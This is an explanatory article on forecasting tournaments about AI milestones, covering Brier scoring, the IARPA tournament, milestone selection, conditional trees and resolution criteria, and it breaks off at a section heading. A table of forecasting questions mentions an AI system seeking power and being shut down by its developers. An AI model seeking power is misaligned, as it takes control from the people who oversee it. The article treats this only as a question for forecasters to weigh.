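# Forecasting tournaments on intermediate AI milestones: design, accuracy and use in policy

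## What is a forecasting tournament on AI milestones, and why ask about intermediate ones?

In a forecasting tournament, many forecasters answer the same questions about the future and are scored once the outcomes are known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as a fair way to find out which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. Psychologists developed the format largely with questions about world politics. Since about 2018, forecasting platforms and research groups have applied it to artificial intelligence, with questions about the top score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), the revenue of the leading companies, or the risk rating a developer gives its newest model. An intermediate milestone is a checkable development of this sort, usually 6 to 24 months away, that comes before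 the outcome people ultimately care about, which for many is AI that can do most human work.

Forecasters in a tournament have to give numbers, and every question has a deadline. Both rules guard against vague forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90%, depending on context, and that a forecaster who seems to be wrong can always say the event nearly happened or is still coming. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe a case where vagueness may have done harm. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had roughly a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds.

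### One question, from wording to score

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited the public to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. One question was how high the best score would be on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

Before anyone can answer such a question, the organisers have to write resolution criteria, the rules for settling it, and name a resolution source, the leaderboard or report they will use to settle it. They usually also give a baseline. Here the best score was 2% when the survey opened. OpenAI then announced o3, a model that scored 24%, so people who entered later had a much higher baseline. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which looks back on the survey, counts 138 entrants before the o3 announcement and 275 after it.

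Each participant's forecast had a median, the score they thought was as likely to be too low as too high. The aggregate forecast was the median of those medians, 40%. The resolution, or official answer, was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Organisers usually score individual forecasters with the Brier score, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. An invented yes-or-no version of the question would be whether the top FrontierMath score will pass 40%. For each answer, the Brier score squares the gap between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if that answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), then adds the two squares. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who said 90% gets (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the answer is yes. If scores had stalled at 39%, the same person would have got 1.62. Someone who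 said 50% gets 0.5 either way. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) calls the rule "proper" because it gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe.

A difference of under two percentage points on one benchmark would thus have moved that forecaster from a nearly perfect score to nearly the worst possible. A single question is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Both calibration and skill can only be judged over many questions. A superforecaster is a generalist with a strong measured record in earlier tournaments, and the project that coined the label gave it to the top 2% of forecasters each year. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note in *Talent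 Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that experts can be identified from their résumés, whereas skilled forecasters have to demonstrate their skill on forecasts that are scored.

### Surveys, markets and contests between machines

An expert survey collects the opinions of people who know a subject. Often nobody scores the answers, because nobody could do so for decades. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

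An exercise's name is a poor guide to whether it is a survey or a tournament. AI Digest called its exercise a survey, but it counts as a tournament because it had common questions, scores and a public leaderboard. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, mixes the two. Some of its questions look ahead to 2040 and others resolve within the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the spring 2026 round, in which panellists forecast the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Panellists forecast how long it would be at 80% success by the end of 2026, and when it would reach eight hours. Once the 2026 result is known, it can be used to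 check the forecasting of people who also answered the second question.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* is a market on a question from AI Digest's 2026 survey, with ten ranges to bet on, from under three months to over seven. The market and the survey produce different evidence, because a market gives a running price but no clean record of what each trader believed. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, left market traders out of their study of individual skill because they could not compute the traders' Brier scores.

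People also confuse forecasting about AI with forecasting by AI. In the AI Forecasting Benchmark, run by the platform Metaculus, AI systems answer questions that can be about elections or commodity prices, and their predictions are compared with those of the platform's human community. A strong result shows that AI systems forecast well, which is a milestone of a kind, but it doesn't predict what AI will be able to do next year. Sarma and colleagues mention this contest in the middle of their case for milestone tournaments, which makes the two kinds of forecasting easier to confuse.

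### Why not ask about AGI directly?

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. AGI has not arrived, and it will arrive only once, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. The RAND team cites an analysis of 95 forecasts of AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. If one forecaster says 2030 and another says 2060, nobody can learn from the AGI question itself which one to believe until it is too late to be useful.

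Other fields have faced this difficulty. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports a talk in which the economist Susan Athey gave the example of measuring how an educational programme affects earnings. Researchers cannot wait ten years for the pay data, so they look for an early measure that predicts the later result. Athey warned that improving the short-term measure can sometimes work against the long-term outcome.

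Milestones due in 6 to 24 months are meant to give an early measure of how well people forecast AI. The argument for using them has two steps. First, asking many people many short-range questions shows who forecasts well at short range. Second, those people deserve more trust at long range. Evidence from outside AI strongly supports the first step. The second is an assumption, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. They write that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on a named benchmark but badly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence in general. If the second step fails, the tournaments still produce useful forecasts of the next two years, but they no longer show whose AGI forecasts to trust.

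The RAND team proposes high-frequency tournaments on 6-to-24-month AI milestones that systematically track each forecaster's accuracy, and sets four priorities. The first is to find leading indicators, meaning near-term results that predict later capabilities. The second is to compare the calibration of machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets on near-term questions. The third is to work out how to use a forecaster's record to weight their longer-range predictions, which the report calls an open problem. The fourth is to standardise question formats and resolution criteria, because a change of wording alone can shift the median answer by decades.

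The credibility weights matter most here because they link the near questions to the far ones, and no one has yet developed that link. Sarma and colleagues also accept that if AGI comes as soon as some laboratory leaders expect, most of their research agenda will be ready too late to matter. Their report is a synthesis drafted mainly by language models, with humans directing and checking the work. Its case for tournaments relies mainly on one precedent.

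### The IARPA tournament, 2011–2015

That precedent is Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community. It aimed to "dramatically enhance the accuracy, precision, and timeliness of intelligence forecasts" (IARPA, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*).

IARPA funded five university-based teams to compete. Each team could recruit forecasters, question them and combine their answers however it liked, but the intelligence community supplied the questions and all teams were judged by Brier score. The tournament included more than 500 questions over four years, on subjects from pandemics to changes of national leadership. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions generally looked more than a month but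 less than a year ahead, and that a reasonable answer was supposed to lie between 10% and 90%, which excludes questions with obvious answers. The wording was precise; in a question about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012, "significant" meant at least 20 infected people and five casualties.

The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led at the University of Pennsylvania, won every year. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. Tetlock and colleagues report that 86.2% of the project's best combined daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and that these forecasts beat the plain average of a control group by 60%.

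The project also ran experiments inside the tournament, and these are more useful to later organisers than its victory. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without a training module of about 45 minutes. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy. After the first year, the project put its 60 top performers into five teams of 12. Mellers and colleagues, in the 2014 paper, found no sign that these forecasters' scores fell back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if their success had been luck. On second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month, these superforecasters' first-week forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone.

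This does not isolate individual skill, because the superforecasters had also gained able teammates and a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues say they do not know how the same people would have done without the title. AI Impacts estimates that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean after all.

The 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues gives better evidence because its main analysis excludes the elite teams. It follows 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts, on 199 questions in all. After the first 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had tried an average of 15 of them, the researchers selected the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and tracked both groups through the rest of the tournament. The gap in accuracy between the groups lasted for two years and averaged more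 than half a standard deviation. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that would be low if accuracy were mostly luck, was 0.88. Circumstances probably explain some of this persistence, since many of the people who had training or teammates in the first year kept them in the second. Even so, accuracy on about 15 questions helped predict accuracy on the next 170 or so.

This tournament became the model because it showed that keeping score can identify people worth listening to. When it released the data, IARPA (2017) highlighted the finding that an average of the historically most accurate forecasters outperforms individual forecasters. Admirers have also claimed more for the tournament than it showed. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such studies, lists the idea that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by 30% as a common misconception.

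This design is hard to copy for AI. For organizers with enough resources, Atanasov and Himmelstein's method for finding superforecasters is to start with thousands of people, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. AI Digest's 2025 survey had 11 questions. Five of those were about benchmark scores, which Epoch AI observes tend to rise together. Anyone who expected fast progress was therefore likely to do well or badly on several at once, so the five questions amount to fewer than five independent tests. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) had about 90 questions and $50,000 in prizes, but a third of the questions were long-term. Both had fewer than 100 short-term questions, which is why RAND's call for high frequency makes sense.

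### The main exercises on AI

| Exercise | Host | Dates | Who forecast | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index questions | Metaculus with the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks AI | 2018–19 | Metaculus users | Measures of AI progress |
| Forecasting AI Progress | Metaculus | December 2020 to May 2023 | Metaculus users | About 90, in short-, medium- and long-term rounds |
| Steinhardt's contest | Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, on the platform Hypermind | From 2021 | Hypermind forecasters, with Metaculus users and machine learning researchers for comparison | Benchmark scores, including the mathematics test MATH |
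| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) | Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Superforecasters and domain experts | Existential risks, plus short-range questions on AI benchmarks |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | AI Digest | Outcomes at the end of 2025 | 421 people, mostly recruited online | 11: five benchmarks, four OpenAI risk ratings, company revenue, public concern |
| LEAP | Forecasting Research Institute | Monthly since June 2025, planned to 2028 | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public | New sets each round on AI progress, adoption and effects |
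| AI Digest survey for 2026 | AI Digest with the AI Futures Project | Entries closed 25 January 2026 | Open to anyone | Benchmarks, revenue, uplift (the boost AI gives to people's work), public opinion |

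## How do organisers choose which milestones to ask about?

A useful milestone meets four criteria. Organisers can determine by a known date whether it has been reached. The outcome is uncertain, because a question with an obvious answer can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. The answer bears on a later outcome that people care about more. Finally, somebody would act differently depending on the answer.

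One of AI Digest's questions for 2025 came close to passing all these tests. It asked whether OpenAI would report a model with a "High" risk rating, before any safeguards, for helping people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. OpenAI published its ratings, so anyone could look up the answer. The median forecaster put the chance at 30%, so the outcome was uncertain. A yes would mean that a widely feared kind of harm had come nearer. It would also matter in practice, because under OpenAI's own rules a released model with that rating should have measures to reduce the risk (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

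Even so, the question nearly failed the most basic test, which is whether it can be resolved. OpenAI replaced its rating scheme in April 2025, and the organisers expected to leave the question unresolved. They eventually resolved it, but they could not resolve a companion question about persuasion, a risk that OpenAI had stopped rating.

### What there is to ask about

Benchmark scores are the easiest milestones to ask about. OSWorld, for example, is a set of 369 everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from screenshots of receipts. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them, and the best AI system at the end of 2024 completed 24.5%. Forecasters can reason from a starting score, a human score and a maximum. It is harder to say what a high score would mean outside the benchmark.

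METR's time horizon measures task length in a more natural unit, hours of skilled human work. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest horizon at 50% success would rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of the year.

Organisers can also ask about single events. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but all of them failed problem 6, usually the hardest. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in 2026. A contest like this has a fixed date and problems that no AI company wrote. But a yes-or-no result doesn't show how far short the systems fell, as a score would.

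Many forecasters care most about the automation of AI research, since AI that improves AI could speed up everything else. It is also among the hardest milestones to define. In Cotra's thought experiment, the leading AI company fires all its technical staff, and the milestone is met if progress on relevant benchmarks slows by less than 25%. Cotra gave this a 10% chance of being true by the end of 2026. No company will run the experiment, so organisers have to look for indirect signs.

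Revenue shows whether customers find AI worth paying for. AI Digest counted only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because the AI revenue of Google or Microsoft is hard to separate from the rest of their business. Binksmith and colleagues also thought this restriction was a fairer test of the models' own value. After xAI bought the social network X, the organisers had to plan to estimate how much of xAI's revenue came from AI.

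Risk levels that laboratories declare, like the OpenAI ratings, relate closely to the dangers people worry about, but they depend on what a company decides to measure and publish. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasts on the weapons question were too low because forecasters expected OpenAI to underreport, which would mean they were forecasting the company's behaviour as well as its technology.

Organisers often settle for asking about things that somebody else already measures. For public opinion, AI Digest asked what percentage of respondents would name computers or advancing technology in the polling firm Gallup's monthly question about the most important problem facing the United States. In late 2024 the figure was around 0.5% or lower. Cotra calls this an awkward measure and would prefer AI's median rank among political issues, but knows of no regular poll that provides it.

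### How much one milestone can tell us

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a milestone can reveal. Suppose that AI is on either a fast path or a slow one, and that you think each equally likely. A certain milestone has an 80% chance of happening by next year on the fast path and a 40% chance on the slow path. If it happens, the probability of the fast path becomes

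(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 67%.

If the milestone isn't reached, the probability falls to 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%. Missing the milestone changes your estimate more than reaching it would, because you had given it a 60% chance of being reached.

If the chances are instead 80% on the fast path and 75% on the slow one, a hit raises your probability of the fast path from 50% to 52%, and a miss lowers it to 44%. You learn very little either way, even though the milestone may be just as famous and just as uncertain as the other one. The ratio of the two chances determines how much you learn from a hit. In the first example it is 2, so a hit doubles the odds of the fast path, but here it is only about 1.07.

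Benchmark questions can fail to settle disagreements about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI points out that some people who expect it to take decades still expect quick gains on benchmarks, but think those gains mean little. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. If two such people agree that a score will probably pass 80%, the result can't settle their disagreement. However, in AI Digest's 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the rest, so the benchmarks provided some information about that dispute.

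The same arithmetic applies to benchmark scores that rise together, as AI Digest's tended to. Once you know one score, a given result on another is about as likely on the fast path as on the slow path, so it adds little information. Organisers do better to look for milestones that can be reached independently of each other.

You also can't know in advance which way a good question will move your forecast. In the first example, there is a 60% chance of ending at 67% and a 40% chance of ending at 25%. The weighted average of those is the 50% you started with. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write forecasting questions, uses this identity in its definition of a "crux", a question whose answer would shift beliefs about a later outcome. A question's worth must therefore depend on how far the answer is likely to move your forecast in either direction.

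### Conditional trees

In real cases, someone has to estimate the 80% and the 40% by judgement. *Forecasting tournaments* had mostly concentrated on finding accurate forecasters rather than on this problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, argued that tournaments were badly suited to questions such as human extinction, partly because good early measures of long-run outcomes are hard to find. It proposed measuring how informative each question is.

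*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that the Forecasting Research Institute tried between May 2022 and October 2023. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that could happen on the way to some final outcome, with a probability for each event given the ones before it. In this study, the final outcome was AI causing human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

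The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They first asked for a probability of extinction. Then they asked the interviewee to think of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, added detail, and said how high the probability of extinction would be if it happened. They repeated the exercise for two later dates. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

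A separate team turned the ideas into 75 resolvable questions, adjusting thresholds where the answer looked too certain. Eight superforecasters then gave snap judgements on all 75, spending about a minute on each question, and colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well picked out the questions they thought those experts would value. The researchers put 13 questions in the main survey, including two popular ones from forecasting platforms, and told the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts each answered three or six of these questions, chosen at random. In a later survey, the researchers gave two more questions from the interviews to the superforecasters only.

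For each question, a participant gave the probability of extinction, P(U), the probability of the event, P(c), and the probability of extinction if the event happened, P(U|c). The probability of extinction if it did not happen follows by arithmetic. The value of information is then

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U)).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. If a probability moves from b to a, the divergence is a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which is zero when nothing changes. An event scores highly if it has a real chance of happening and would change the forecast substantially. Events that almost certainly won't happen usually score low, even if they would completely change the forecast.

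Somebody who is nearly sure there will be no extinction has little left to learn, so their raw scores are always small. The researchers therefore divided each score by that person's highest possible score, which is the value of learning the final outcome. The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that they expect the question to remove. In the fast-and-slow example, the milestone with chances of 80% and 40% would remove about 12% of the uncertainty, and the one with chances of 80% and 75% would remove about 0.3%.

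These are the average scores of some of the questions, as a share of the maximum:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
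| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts say extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
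| Machines match human intelligence (a popular platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI makes over $1 million a year of purchases on its own | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve around 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times higher on average than the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Popular questions about AI films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

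This is good evidence that popularity is a poor way to choose questions, but weak evidence about which questions are best. One superforecaster was responsible for most of the 3.55% in the table. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Scenarios in which the event happens therefore made up half of their extinction risk, and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. Its average score for the other seven was about 0.5%.

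The ninefold advantage also reflects the views of sceptics. All eight superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% or less when they rated the questions, with an average of 0.25%. The experts, whose average was 16.8%, rated only two of the popular questions, and ranked one of them, on machines matching human intelligence, third out of 13. The first round of filtering may also have discarded good questions. As a check, the researchers had picked the question about AI purchases at random from the bottom half of the list, and the experts ranked it second among those for 2030.

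All of these scores rest on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and those predictions may be wrong. *CruxBench* offers a way to check them by comparing a forecasting platform's probability for the final outcome just before a crux resolves with its probability afterwards. This only works once questions have resolved, which for the institute's own list means waiting until at least 2030.

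The high-scoring questions on the list are poorly suited to a tournament on the next 6 to 24 months, because most are about disasters or states of affairs decades away. The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, more likely ones. Deep-learning revenue is an exception, since it is ordinary and fairly easy to measure, and the superforecasters ranked it second among the questions for 2030. But *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which describes a related project at the institute with the same superforecasters, found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be strong cruxes.

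Benchmark questions may still be useful, because the ranking depends on the final outcome, and extinction by 2100 is only one choice. Someone asking when AI will be able to do most human work could use the same procedure and get a very different list. The main obstacle would be the effort required, since the institute needed more than 20 interviews, a team of question writers and a panel willing to spend hours on conditional forecasts. The experts were much more willing to suggest questions than to rate them.

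### How AI Digest and LEAP choose

AI Digest's organisers chose questions based on a theory of what matters, which Epoch AI calls an "AI 2027 worldview" after a scenario that Lifland co-wrote. In that scenario, AI automates AI research, capabilities surge, and serious dangers follow. About half of the 2025 survey covered benchmarks with some connection to AI research. The organisers chose RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, because people who disagree about future AI progress often disagree about how much AI will speed up research. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. OSWorld and FrontierMath are less directly related to AI research, through computer use and technical reasoning. The rest of the survey covered the risk ratings, revenue and the Gallup poll.

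For 2026 the organisers again picked the developments they thought most important to track, according to the AI Futures Project, and they added uplift. At least two of the capability questions differed in kind from the previous year's. One, whose text appears in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single number. The other is about how quickly METR's time horizon doubles.

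The Forecasting Research Institute chose LEAP's questions with policymakers in mind. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they recruited the kind of prominent experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. Each monthly round has a theme. The first was general AI progress, the second AI in scientific discovery, and the third adoption and social effects. The questions range much more widely than AI Digest's. Panellists forecast what share of American work hours generative AI will assist, what share of US electricity AI will use, what share of adults will use AI for companionship every day, and what share of sales revenue from new drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI.

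LEAP also gets some of its questions from its own panel. In *Introducing LEAP*, a team member explains that they asked panellists to list, in their own words, things such as the cognitive limitations of AI, then used the most common answers to write a resolvable question for the next round. This method is similar to the conditional-tree interview but takes less work. It shows what experts are thinking about, but not how much the answer to a question would change their views.

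AI Digest's method produces a short list of questions that resolve within about a year, so every forecaster soon gets a score. But the list's value depends on the theory used to choose it. If AI changes the world mainly through drug discovery or companionship, AI Digest's forecasters could score well without having forecast anything that mattered. LEAP is less vulnerable to that mistake, but the experts who answer its longer-range questions will wait years for their scores.

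### Precise questions and important ones

Milestones that are easier to measure tend to be less informative about what we really want to know. The AI Futures Project faced this trade-off when choosing indicators for its model of when AI will take over coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compares three indicators: time horizon, uplift and revenue. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and is a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue. Yet the forecasters gave most weight to uplift, partly because they had a clearer idea of what level of uplift would correspond to an automated coder than of what revenue or time horizon would.

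Somebody has to announce the answer to a tournament question, so question writers usually replace the milestone they care about with a related one they can check. The replacement can be quite odd. One expert interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues thought the key warning sign would be an advanced AI that plans and is aware of its strategic situation, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The team turned this into a question about whether Carlsmith will say, by 2030, that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. Anyone can settle the question by asking him, but forecasters have to predict his opinion as well as the state of AI.

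LEAP uses a milder form of the same method. Its organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked which one the average panellist will pick in 2030. The question covers far more than any benchmark could, but the answer will depend on how panellists interpret three long descriptions.

Organisers need both precise questions and important ones. A list of only precise questions rewards people who are good at extending trend lines, while forecasters get too little reliable feedback from important questions alone. AI Digest's mixture of benchmarks and real-world measures seems a sensible compromise for a one-year survey.

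### When the benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to its maximum that it no longer separates systems. This makes it hard for organisers to choose benchmarks well in advance, because one that looks very hard when the survey opens may be nearly saturated when the survey closes.

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model had access to tools, which probably accounts for some of the rise. Even so, most of the gap to a perfect score closed in less than two years, which is within the time range of an intermediate milestone.

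Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly, although it should have been a safer choice because it consists of real freelance projects and counts how often an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported a best result of 2.5% in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). About a year later, the release of Claude Fable 5.2 roughly doubled the top score. Anthropic's figure for it was 41.3%, compared with about 21% for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

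A question about a benchmark whose top score is already near the maximum does little to show whether AI progress is fast or slow. The chance that the score will pass 90% might be 98% if progress is fast and 95% if it is slow, so by Bayes' rule a yes would barely change the odds between the two. A benchmark with fast-rising scores can still make an excellent question, as Humanity's Last Exam would have in early 2025, but it causes problems when organisers want to repeat the question every year and compare the answers.

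The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be lower than forecasters assume. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified could be solved by at least one of the many models it had tested, and cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors. Anyone forecasting 95% would have been assuming that models could solve some of the faulty problems. On RE-Bench, where scores can go above 1, some people forecast scores higher than the maximum of about 1.8 implied by the organisers' own background notes.

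A single event can stop providing new milestones all at once. In July 2026, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Organisers who want another olympiad milestone will have to ask about something other than the score, such as the cost of achieving a perfect one.

Organisers can make room for further progress on a test in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to use a harder version of the same test. Epoch AI added a fourth tier of research-level problems to FrontierMath in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* records that AI models had collectively solved 17 of the tier's 48 private problems by January 2026. The addition delayed the point at which models would max out the test, but a new tier also starts a new series with no past results to extrapolate from.

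Organisers can also ask about a benchmark whose problems are replaced regularly, such as LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the top score on the benchmark's hard problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set. Scores on later sets could be lower, so models are less likely to reach the maximum and stay there, but a change in the score may be due to the new problems rather than the models.

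AI Digest's two newer questions avoid a fixed maximum. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to its index as models approach the maximum score on the old ones, and a doubling time can stay the same however long the tasks become. Both still require someone to produce hard enough tasks. Cotra noted in January 2026 that METR would need new ones to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately. About a month later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

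## How is a milestone turned into a question that can be settled?

Once organisers have chosen a milestone, they have to write resolution criteria that two people could apply separately and get the same answer. Forecasters need these criteria too, because a small change in them can change the best forecast. The table lists the details that the criteria need to specify. All the example rules except the last come from a Manifold question about whether AI will score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2028.

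| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| The quantity | Average accuracy on FrontierMath, which must be above 85.0% |
| The date | Reported before midnight Pacific Time on 1 January 2028 |
| Which systems count | Any fully automated computer method |
| Tools, computing power and training data | Unlimited computing power, but no training on the test problems |
| Whose reports count | Any credible blog post, preprint or paper, at the question writer's discretion |
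| What happens if the source disappears | The organiser makes a best guess from public information |

The question's writer later added the rule on computing power as a clarification. The last rule comes from the comments on a Manifold market about AI Digest's 2025 FrontierMath question. The organiser expected Epoch AI to share scores on the original version of the benchmark, and told traders that a best guess would be used if it didn't.

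A trader on that market also asked what would happen if AI Digest announced a score from a system that was ineligible under the rules. The organiser replied that the best eligible score would decide the question, so even a trusted source's announcement has to be checked against the criteria.

When a milestone is based on a contest designed for people, the rules also have to cover how much people can help the AI. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* let people translate the problems into a formal language for the AI, as long as the translation didn't supply the answer or make a problem easier for a human competitor. The AI also had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. The question's writer doubted that most of these complications would come up.

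### Yes or no, how much, or by when

Suppose organisers want to know how quickly METR's time horizon is growing. They can ask whether it will reach eight hours by the end of 2026, how long it will be by then, or when it will reach eight hours.

A yes-or-no question is the easiest to answer and to score. But someone who gives a 5% chance of reaching an eight-hour threshold might expect four hours or seven, and the answer doesn't show which. The organisers also have to guess a good threshold in advance. If they set it too high or too low, nearly everyone gives the same answer.

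In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Asking for a number distinguishes between forecasters who would all have said "no" if asked whether the horizon would reach eight hours. LEAP panellists also give a 25th and a 75th percentile to show how unsure they are. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the typical 25th percentile was 9%, which means a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. Giving these answers takes panellists longer and requires them to understand percentiles.

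Readers can easily misread summaries of numeric forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by 2030. This is the share of experts whose median forecast was a score of at least 90%, not the probability of saturation. If every expert had given saturation a 40% chance, the share would have been zero, because every median would have been below 90%.

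Prediction markets often split a numeric question into ranges, and these ranges can go out of date. Manifold's first market on AI Digest's FrontierMath question had ranges such as 3% to 5%. After AI systems did better than expected, a later Manifold market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, offered new ranges, the highest from 65% to 100%. Ranges also require a rule for scores exactly on a boundary, and this market assigned them to the higher range.

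"By what date" questions are the most convenient for planning, and they reveal differences that short-range questions miss. The LEAP groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, but their median dates for the horizon reaching eight hours were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for members of the public. However, nobody knows when such a question will resolve.

A forecast given as a date also can't express the belief that something may never happen. For AGI, the institute therefore asked for the probability that it would arrive before 2100, and then for the year if it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who gave those answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast without mentioning that it assumes AGI arrives before 2100.

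### Three hard cases on MATH

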